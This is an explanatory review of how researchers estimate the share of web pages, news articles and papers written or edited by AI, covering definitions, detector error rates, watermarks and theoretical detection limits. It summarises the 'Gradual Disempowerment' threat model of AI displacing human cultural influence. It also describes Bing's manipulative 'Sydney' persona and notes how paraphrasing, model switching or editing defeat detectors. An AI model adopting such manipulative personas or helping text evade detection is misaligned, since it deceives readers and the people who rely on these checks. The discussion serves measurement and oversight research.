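# Measuring the AI-generated share of text, media and scholarly output

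## What an AI-generated share counts

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such models to write or revise web pages, news articles, scientific papers and peer reviews. Related models produce songs, images and video. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the material now in circulation was made or revised with these models. They usually report an AI-generated share, which is the fraction of a defined set of items that AI produced or substantially edited, under a stated definition.

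Estimates of the AI-generated share differ widely. For the web alone, those published in 2026 include 10%, 24%, 35% and about 50%. The instruments make errors, but a good part of the spread would remain even if they were perfect, because the researchers were counting different things.

### Four choices behind every share

Anyone who estimates an AI-generated share has to choose what unit to count, what test decides whether an item is AI-generated, what population of items to measure, and whether to include everything available or only new items.

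An AI-generated share counts labeled units, which can be sentences, pages, papers or songs. Whole documents are the easiest to count, but people who write with a model seldom have it write the whole document. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues had 99 people write short texts, most of them with a model's help, in an editor that logged every insertion and deletion. In the average text, the model supplied about half of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and authorship switched between person and model 23 times. A single yes-or-no label for the document loses this detail. Labeling each sentence would preserve more of it, but detection software performs poorly on short passages. For this reason, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. It also scores a comment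 thread as one document, regardless of who wrote the comments.

Researchers agree least on what counts as AI-generated. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition in the field. One definition they quote covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", so a text would count if a chatbot had only checked its grammar. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023), by contrast, restricts the term to model output that nobody has significantly changed. It is useful to distinguish fully AI-generated text, whose wording or content comes from a model with little or no human editing, from AI-edited text, which a person drafts and a model revises.

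A threshold can turn these differences of degree into a rule. If a text has *T* tokens and a model wrote *A* of them, its AI ratio is *A*/*T*, and the text counts as AI-generated when

*A*/*T* ≥ τ

for some cut-off τ between 0 and 1. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study from a digital marketing agency, in effect sets τ near one half: an article counts once most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers pages that AI probably wrote or "substantially edited", with no number attached. Many researchers who build test collections never state a cut-off at all. Dycke and colleagues examined two widely used collections in which every document carries the AI label, although some contain no AI tokens whatever. With τ at one half, roughly a third of those documents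 would lose the label.

No value of τ can detect a model's help if none of the model's words appear in the text. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, a news report on Graphite's figure, mentions outlining as one of the uses that blur the line between "AI" and "human". An article that a person wrote from a model's outline has an AI ratio of zero, but it is still co-written in the broad sense, meaning that both a person and a model contributed wording or ideas.

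The AI-generated share depends on the population measured as much as on the definition used. Using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages roughly once a month, Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, against 17.0% of pages with no English. The estimate was 29.5% for .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses. One team produced all these estimates with one method, so the differences come from the choice of pages. Common Crawl also omits pages behind logins, content inside apps, and many large social media platforms. Graphite's population is narrower still, covering only English articles and listicles of at least 100 words. Companies commission many such pieces to attract search traffic, which may be why they use models to write them.

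The remaining choice is between a stock share and a flow share. A stock share is the AI-generated share of everything available at a given date, while a flow share covers only what people newly published in a given period. Pew Research Center reported both. In its sample of English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, but the proportion was over a third among pages dating from after ChatGPT's release. The overall figure is lower because most pages in the sample predate ChatGPT's release. If none of those older pages involve AI, the newer pages can make up no more than 30% of the sample.

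News coverage tends to report only one kind of share. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) put the stock share in its headline. Two weeks later, *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) led with the flow share, one in three new web pages. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily think the share had tripled in two weeks. Pew's flow share is also an average over more than three and a half years in which AI use was rising, so the proportion among pages from the last few months is probably higher.

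A hypothetical archive of 100 pages shows how much these choices can change the measured share. People wrote 60 of the pages before 2022, without AI. Of the 40 from the past year, 10 are fully AI-generated, 10 are AI-edited, and 20 were written by people without AI.

| | Counting only fully AI-generated pages | Counting AI-edited pages as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stock share (all 100 pages) | 10 of 100 = 10% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
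| Flow share (the 40 new pages) | 10 of 40 = 25% | 20 of 40 = 50% |

All four figures are correct, and they range from 10% to 50% even though no detector was involved. Counting sentences instead of pages would change the figure again. If every page has ten sentences and the model rewrote only one on each AI-edited page, AI accounts for 110 of the archive's 1,000 sentences, or 11%, compared with 20% when counting pages.

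Definitions do not explain all the differences between estimates. Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% are both stock shares of English-language pages, drawn from the same archive a month apart, under similar-sounding definitions. Some of the gap must come from details of sampling and from how each team handled its software's errors.

### Why researchers have to infer AI use

The simplest method would be to ask authors whether they used AI, or to read what they declare, but in most places they declare very little. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, manually checked 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged, and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94.0% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. A few of those articles may have been false positives with nothing to disclose, but too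 few to change the result much.

Academic publishing has more rules on disclosing AI use, but not much more disclosure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites work by He and Bu, who found policies on language models at about 70% of the journals they analysed but explicit disclosures in only about 0.1% of the full texts they examined from 2023 onwards, though the rate was rising. Disclosure also depends heavily on what the publisher asks for. In a sample of engineering articles from 2025, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted statements of AI use in 7.0% of those from Elsevier, which requests a separate declaration, and 1.4% of those from Wiley. It found none in those from the American Chemical Society, although some chemists probably used AI. Disclosure therefore gives only a loose lower bound on use.

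Computer science is a partial exception. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Some of these statements are copied, which makes them weak evidence of what the authors did. The same one appeared word for word in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions.

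The text itself usually doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. As Geng and Poibeau point out, an examiner has only the finished sentence to go on. Word processors and websites do not normally keep a history of edits, so Dycke and colleagues had to build a special editor to capture one. A model's developer can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can later recognise, but human editing weakens it. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, had no watermarks to work with in their collection of archived websites, so they relied on style, like most researchers in the area.

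### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a program that takes a text or media file and returns a score or label for AI involvement. The flag rate is the fraction of items that it labels as AI, before any correction. How close the flag rate comes to the true share depends on the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags an item that involves AI. The false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an item that people made without AI. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

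The invented archive can serve again. Of its 100 pages, 20 involve AI (fully generated or edited) and 80 do not. Suppose a detector produces these results:

| | Page involves AI | Page made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 15 | 8 |
| Detector does not flag it | 5 | 72 |

The sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The flag rate is 23%. In practice a researcher sees only the row totals, 23 flagged pages and 77 unflagged, and cannot tell directly which flags are wrong.

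Here the flag rate is close to the true share of 20%, but only because the 5 misses and the 8 false alarms nearly cancel out. The same detector would flag about 10 of 100 pages from 2019, all of them wrongly, and about 75 of 100 pages that all involve AI. The flag rate overstates low shares and understates high ones, but a researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them.

A detector's error rates are hard to measure, especially its sensitivity. False positives can be measured by running the detector on text from before ChatGPT. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of articles in the journal JAMA Network Open, found that the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2% of the articles from each month of that earlier period. Measuring sensitivity is harder because it requires texts that certainly involve AI and resemble the ones under study.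 The detector flagged 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. It may have missed more than half of the real cases, or many of those authors may have used the model too lightly to reach the study's 10% threshold, in which case the detector was correct not to flag their papers. We can't tell which explanation is right without a record of how each paper was written. Sensitivity can only be measured against a particular definition of AI involvement, so this step also requires deciding what qualifies.

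Error rates also describe a detector's performance over many texts and show very little about any one of them. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its newly chosen winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A wrong flag on one story would hardly matter to an estimate of a share if the overall error rates were known, but the case against the author rests entirely on that flag.

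### Why anyone wants the number

Developers who train new models on text from the web have a practical reason to ask how much of it came from earlier models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a larger concern, that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and thought in each, without any sudden seizure of power by machines. Cultural disempowerment is the loss of human influence over what culture is produced, selected and passed on. Until now every story, custom or belief has needed people to make it and repeat it, which set some limit on how far a culture could drift from what people want or need. An AI-generated share seems to measure how far that dependence has weakened, and the paper does propose a measure of this type, the proportion of widely consumed content created primarily by humans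 rather than AI. Because it covers only widely consumed content, it differs from a share of all the pages in an archive, many of which hardly anyone reads.

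## Three views of what the shares show

Researchers disagree about what an AI-generated share shows even when they accept the figure. Some think the share can be measured well enough to track, and that it should be tracked because it bears on how much influence people keep over their culture. Others think the detectors behind most estimates are too unreliable for that purpose. Still others object that even a perfect detector would measure the wrong thing, since a text's influence depends on whose ideas it carries and how many people read it. Few researchers hold one of these views and reject the rest, but the views are easier to follow separately.

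### The share can be measured and should be tracked

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for tracking. They treat culture as a process of evolution in which ideas, practices and beliefs are variants that compete to spread, and they argue that the variants' dependence on human hosts has helped people. Useful variants, such as recipes, craft skills or ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because they strengthened the communities that adopted them. Harmful variants spread too, but a practice that badly damaged its community usually disappeared when that community lost out to others. People also steer culture on purpose, through teaching, criticism and moderation. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned selection is harder to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a culture without it.

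Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to write, choose and repeat them. AI could eventually take over all of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the persona entered the training data of later models. Models from other developers now adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Kulveit and colleagues see in Sydney a cultural pattern that persists because machines reproduce it easily.

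They also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but still becomes marginal. They compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The number of human-made works could keep rising throughout such a change even as the human share fell.

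Kulveit and colleagues argue that people must be able to detect and measure a loss of influence in order to respond to it. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP and workers' share, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. For culture, they propose tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that humans make, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become, and how the transmission of culture changes as AI spreads. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to judge them against. A series of measurements started now would at least let researchers compare later values with earlier ones.

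In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) gives a reason not to wait until people notice the change themselves. Culture shapes what people want, so people whose culture has drifted from their interests may feel no loss.

Visokay and colleagues make a more immediate case about the public web, which companies and governments use to address people and developers use as their largest source of training text. As models write more of the web, they help set the conventions for how information reaches the public. An institution that publishes model-written text implicitly endorses those conventions as its own. Later models then train on the same pages, and in the extreme case their writing would become less like people's and more like that of earlier models.

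Visokay and colleagues also answer the doubt that the share can be measured. They estimate each detector's errors and include the remaining uncertainty in their result. They estimate the share across all languages at about 24% for August 2026. Under their model, the true share has a 95% chance of lying between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval).

### Detectors are too unreliable to carry such weight

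Even the best possible detector would make some errors. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries over all possible essays. The human lottery draws essay *x* with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), and the AI lottery draws it with probability *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*). A detector that knew both probabilities exactly would assign each essay to the likelier source, and it would still be wrong whenever the essay came from the other one. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

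½ Σ min{*P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)},

where the sum runs over every possible essay. The sum is the overlap between human and AI writing. If the overlap is 20%, the best possible detector gets one essay in ten wrong. A longer text may contain more evidence and so reduce the overlap, but better software cannot.

In practice nobody knows either distribution, and Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a mathematician proving a lemma and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. Model output also varies with the version, the prompt and any later editing. An error rate measured on one kind of writing may therefore not hold for another. Schnell is discussing single essays, but the point also applies to shares, because correcting a flag rate requires error rates that hold for the population being measured.

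The errors do vary a great deal. On web pages archived before 2022, the main detector used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. Such differences make it hard to compare groups. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, global health had the highest flag rate of any field, at 8.6%. The researchers suggest that writers in this field who are not primarily English speakers turn to models for help. They also note that writing in a second language may itself affect a detector, and they could not reliably identify those writers to separate the two explanations. They describe their figures as an estimate, not a definitive account of how many articles involved AI.

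A record of who wrote each text would settle the matter, but ordinary published text seldom comes with one. Human judgment cannot replace that record, since the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found that people, on average, are not reliably better than chance at telling AI content from human content. Researchers know who wrote the texts in their test collections, but *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) raises the possibility that detectors learn to tell the collections apart rather than human from AI authors. Visokay and colleagues may have seen a related problem on the web. Their detector's false positives clustered within particular sites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates rather than the writing.

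Detector companies are also closely involved in the research. Staff of Pangram Labs co-wrote *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, and the company's detector supplied the labels. The paper cites the company's own false-positive rate of 0.001% on news text. An outside evaluation, not necessarily of the same kind of text, found a rate of 0.08%, which is still low but 80 times the company's figure. Developers' figures have proved optimistic before. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed 95% accuracy for a detector it released in 2019, and that later evaluations found much lower rates.

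Visokay and colleagues received research credits from Pangram, though they say the company did not direct their decisions or review their work before release. The medical study had no financial relationship with Originality.AI, whose detector it used, but it adopted the company's recommended cut-off and its definition of a positive case, more than 10% AI-generated text. The objection therefore does not depend on bad faith, since a detector's maker has a large say in what the label means, and every share based on that label depends on the maker's choices.

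### The share measures the wrong thing

In 2025 the machine-learning conference ICML banned its peer reviewers from using language models. In 2026 it began to let them use models to edit and clarify their reviews. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, think the new policy is right to distinguish reviews by whether the ideas came from a person or a machine. A reviewer who reads a paper, forms a judgment and has a model tidy the prose has done the work that authors expect, unlike one who asks a model for the whole review. But software that scores how heavily a model edited a text may rate the two reviews about the same, because a model produced the final wording of both. Duarte and colleagues therefore built a detector that also compares the claims in a review with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper.

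A model can also contribute ideas that leave little trace in the wording. Schnell offers his own paper as an example. He asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty, and suggested a link to Alan Turing's imitation game. The model connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures, found candidate literature and drafted some passages. Schnell chose the direction of the argument, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. A detector could examine only the final wording of the published paper. Schnell argues that a single label merges separate questions: where the ideas and structure came from, who wrote and revised the sentences, and how heavily the author relied on help.

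Dycke and colleagues point out that rules on AI use typically address the content of AI-written passages or the intent behind them, while most definitions used in detection ignore both. They describe an alternative in which an AI-written sentence counts only if its prompt broke a policy, such as one that allows writers to ask for grammar corrections but not for arguments. Two identical texts could then deserve different labels, which no detector could assign correctly from the words alone.

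A count of items also gives each one equal weight, however few people see it. An attention-weighted share counts each item in proportion to the time or views that people give it. If item *i* receives attention *a*<sub>i</sub>, and *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an AI-generated item and 0 for any other, the attention-weighted share is

Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose a site publishes 100 articles. Fifty are AI-generated and have 10 readers each, and the other 50 have 190 readers each. The AI-generated share is 50%, but the attention-weighted share is 5% (500 of 10,000 readings).

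Existing data suggest that the two shares may well differ. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that its detector flagged 1.7% of articles from newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% of those from smaller ones. On the web, Visokay and colleagues found AI text least common on the most central sites, which have many links from other well-linked sites. They measured centrality with PageRank, which can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend on a site. Over the whole study period, the least central 90% of sites had 38% of the pages but would receive only 21% of that person's time. The most central 0.001% had 4% of the pages and would receive 30% of the time. Links are only a rough proxy for readers, but a page on an obscure site probably has less influence than one on a major platform.

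AI can also influence culture without adding to the count of AI-generated work. Sahoo points to recommendation systems, which help determine what people see, and to AI companions and tutors, with whom people may develop their values and beliefs. Private conversations with a chatbot do not appear in public archives, and a recommendation system may promote work made entirely by people.

### Where the views part

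These views are largely compatible. Kulveit and colleagues want a measurement, but only of widely consumed content, so they already accept that attention matters. They also list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Visokay and colleagues publish a share but warn that a detector's output and thresholds are not equivalent to actual authorship. Sahoo's proposed Cultural Human Influence Index weights production by attention and adds measures of selection, participation and diversity.

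Someone could consistently believe that human influence is worth tracking, that a good measure would follow ideas and attention, and that current detectors cannot supply one. They might then look for a different kind of evidence. Schnell recommends preserving evidence while people are writing, in the form of draft histories, notes or authenticated workspaces. Such records would help with new work, but they could not reveal the AI-generated share of the many pages already published without them.

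The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

1. Can detectors tell machine text from human text? Large surveys of the web and the press depend on them. Schnell's argument is that overlap limits what any detector can do, and that good results on one kind of writing may not carry over to another.

2. Can researchers correct for detectors' errors when they estimate a share? The correction depends on knowing both error rates, and sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure.

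3. What counts as AI-generated when a person and a model write together? Most detectors go by the wording. Duarte and colleagues would also consider where the ideas and judgments came from, which can give a different answer for the same text.

4. Does output matter, or attention? A page that nobody reads has little direct effect on the public, but it may still enter the training data of later models. The answer may therefore depend on whether the concern is with readers or with models.

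5. Does a rising share indicate that people are losing influence over culture? Kulveit and colleagues propose the human-made proportion of widely consumed content as one indicator among several. But the AI-generated share could rise because people use models to express their own ideas, and people could lose influence through recommendation systems and chatbots while the share stayed the same.

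## How detectors tell machine text from human text

A language model writes by choosing one token after another based on probabilities, and its choices leave statistical traces. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is. Others learn which patterns separate machine text from human text by training on many labeled examples. Still others look for a watermark that the model's developer added.

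### Predictability tests

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Suppose a text has *L* tokens, and a model *q* gives the token at position *i* a probability *q*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) after reading everything before it. The logarithm of the perplexity is the average

log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ log *q*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>).

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to choosing each token from 2.8 equally likely options. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose tokens that they and similar models rate as likely. People more often choose words that no model would rank among the most likely.

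Perplexity also depends on the subject, so it is a poor test by itself. A recipe is easy to predict whoever writes it. A model's story about a heron that repairs clocks is hard to predict, because a program that has not seen the request has no reason to expect herons and clocks together. Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by using a second, closely related model *p*. At each position, *p* gives a probability to every token *v* in the vocabulary. The cross-perplexity measures how unlikely those suggestions are, on average, according to *q*:

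log X-PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) log *q*<sub>i</sub>(*v*).

The Binoculars score is the ratio

*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL.

The score *B* is a text's log-perplexity, which depends on the words the writer chose, divided by its log cross-perplexity, which depends on the words a model would have suggested at the same points. Machine text scores low because its words are at least as predictable as a model's own suggestions. In an invented example, a machine-written story about a heron has a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.4, so *B* is 0.88. A recipe by a human cook has a log-perplexity of 2.6 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.4, so *B* is 1.08. Perplexity alone would have misidentified the recipe as the machine text, because the recipe's perplexity is lower.

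DetectGPT, an earlier method, makes small changes to a text and checks whether they make it less probable under a model. Duarte and colleagues explain that such changes tend to lower the probability of the model's own text but have no such consistent effect on human text. The commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which the research group Epoch AI describes as how much the surprise varies across a text.

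None of these tests needs labeled training examples, but the choice of underlying model matters. Visokay and colleagues tried Binoculars with two pairs of models and kept only the version built on Falcon-7B. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.702 on English text. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

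### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from texts whose origin is known. How well it works depends heavily on which texts its developers choose. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes Pangram Labs' method, called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. The developers pair human documents with "mirrors", model-written texts of similar length on the same subject, and train a network to tell them apart. They then run it on a large reserve of human writing and collect the documents it wrongly flags. They make mirrors of those documents, add the new pairs to the training set and train again. Because the two texts in a pair share a subject, the network has to rely on how they are written. Repeatedly finding wrongly flagged documents and retraining on them also lowers the false-positive rate.

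EditLens, which Thai and colleagues at Pangram Labs and elsewhere published in 2026, estimates how much a model has edited a text, because a yes-or-no label does not suit text that a person wrote and a model revised. Its training data pair human texts with versions that a model has edited. A program measures how much each text changed, and a network learns to predict that amount from the edited version alone, so it can assess a new text without the original.

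EditLens returns a score, which users need cut-offs to turn into labels. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) labels text as human if it scores below 0.16, edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above that. Pangram, the commercial detector from the company of the same name, has used EditLens technology since version 3. For one such version, the company set the cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with two grades of assistance in the middle. Scores from different versions may not be equivalent.

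The network learns for itself which features to use, and these probably include word choice. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A single score doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the amount of editing as scope multiplied by intensity, so a light polish of a whole essay can score the same as a complete rewrite of one paragraph. Totals from its word-level method correlate closely with EditLens scores (0.91 and 0.94 in two tests). They rise when a model edits a text further, fall when a person edits AI text, and barely change when one person edits another's work.

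General-purpose models can now detect machine text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models a document and a prompt asking who wrote its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, which included human drafts that a model had polished, average accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some models were also far cheaper than Pangram. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. The models also give reasons for their answers, though the reasons can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must predate language models because it mentioned an early date. On AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it made this argument.

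### Watermarks

A watermark biases a model's choice of words according to a secret rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes from step to step and looks random to anyone without the key. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often when several words would do but usually still picks the same word when only one fits.

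Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of *T* tokens written without the watermark should contain about γ*T* of them. For an actual count *G*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

If γ is one half, a 200-token passage written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 140 gives a *z* of about 5.7, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million passages. The tester can therefore calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from a collection of human writing, and Duarte and colleagues note that some schemes have a proven guarantee.

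A watermark appears only in text from models whose developers add one, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out. Later editing also removes green tokens. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text, and a survey based on watermarks would give only a lower bound on the AI-generated share.

### Accuracy on known texts

The two open detectors that Visokay and colleagues used on the web perform almost equally well on fully AI-generated English. One is open Pangram, the classifier released with EditLens, and the other is the Falcon version of Binoculars. Visokay and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of human texts, then tested both on RAID, a public collection covering many models and subjects, with machine text largely from 2023. Sensitivity was 0.720 for open Pangram and 0.727 for Binoculars,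 so each missed more than a quarter of the AI texts.

Both open detectors did much worse in other languages, with sensitivities of 0.363 and 0.151 on a multilingual collection. Pangram 4, the company's current commercial series, had a sensitivity of 0.708 on the same collection, so the texts evidently contain signs of machine writing that the open detectors do not use.

Results also depend on whether a detector was trained on text similar to the test set. Open Pangram is nearly perfect on the EditLens test set, which comes from the same collection as its training data. If Visokay and colleagues had included those results, they would have measured Open Pangram's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English as 0.899 instead of 0.725.

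The company's own figures for its commercial detector are far better. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a false-negative rate (the share of AI texts missed) of 0.34%, and an AUROC of 0.9916. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the false-positive rate comes from a million English samples of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The three figures cannot all describe one score on one test set, since error rates that low would mean an AUROC above 0.996. On RAID, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that open Pangram had missed and 4% of those it had caught. Together, these rates imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the collection, nearly forty times the company's false-negative rate.

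Independent researchers have confirmed Pangram's low false-positive rate more clearly than its low miss rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, matched 1,992 human passages from six genres with texts from four models. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, GPTZero and Originality.ai did somewhat worse, and an older open classifier often performed close to chance. Epoch AI retested the three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages by well-known writers and two sets of 297 AI passages. A model wrote one set from short, plain requests and the other in imitation of a particular author.

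In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) gave the detector Pangram a harder test. They had 23 model versions reduce published abstracts to key points and write new abstracts from those points, then ran 400 rewrites from each version through Pangram. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human.

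| Test | AI texts | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | RAID, English | Open Pangram | 1% by design | 28% |
| Visokay and colleagues | RAID, English | Binoculars | 1% by design | 27% |
| Epoch AI | Plain requests | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Imitated styles | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 30 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, by model version |
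| Desai and colleagues | Fully AI texts from 24 datasets | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, but the low false-positive rate agrees with the independent tests. The miss rate varies much more. In Epoch AI's imitation test, Pangram missed 1% of the fiction and 25% of the scientific writing. Paraphrasing can cause further misses, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) note in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*.

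Nakajima and Mizuno found the widest range of miss rates, using the same abstracts and instructions for every model. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. To find out why, they trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a vendor's earlier versions usually caught most rewrites by the next version, but it caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Adding examples of the new model to the training data helped, but a single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

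Pangram Labs retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, so the 79.8% figure may not apply to its successor. Anyone who tracks a share over time still has to account for writers changing models. If many switch to one that a detector recognises poorly, the flag rate can fall while AI use rises.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether researchers count intermediate labels such as "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" also counted. A survey that includes AI-edited text will therefore misclassify some additional human-written text.

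### Non-native writers

Much of the distrust of detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time often mistook writing by people with English as a second language for machine text. Predictability tests are especially prone to this error because learners tend to use common words and familiar constructions, which lower perplexity. OpenAI withdrew a text classifier the same year for low accuracy, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note.

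Later false-positive rates are much lower, but most come from the companies that sell the detectors. On texts of at least 300 words, Pangram reports a rate of 0.02% for non-native writers and zero for native ones. It quotes rates of 1.4% and 1.3%, respectively, for Turnitin, which sells software to schools and universities. GPTZero reports that its detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of the English-test essays that Liang and colleagues had used, and labelled another 6.6% as possibly AI.

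The improvement is probably real, since today's classifiers learn from far more varied human writing than a perplexity threshold takes into account. But a good result on the 2023 essays is weak evidence for it, because developers can easily train on a public benchmark once it is released, as Pangram warns in its own documentation. A low average rate for non-native writers could also hide a higher rate for some first languages or kinds of writing.

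### The impossibility argument

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must become less reliable as models learn to write more like people. Their proof uses the total variation distance between human and machine writing,

TV = ½ Σ |*P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) − *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)|,

where *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities that a person and a model produce text *x*. TV is 0 if both produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. It equals one minus the overlap that Schnell uses to find the lowest possible error rate.

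Any detector flags some set of texts, and on no set can its sensitivity and its false-positive rate differ by more than TV, so

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. That curve can never rise above the line given by the inequality, or above 1. The area under this ceiling gives the bound

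AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

When TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. When TV is 0, every detector is guessing.

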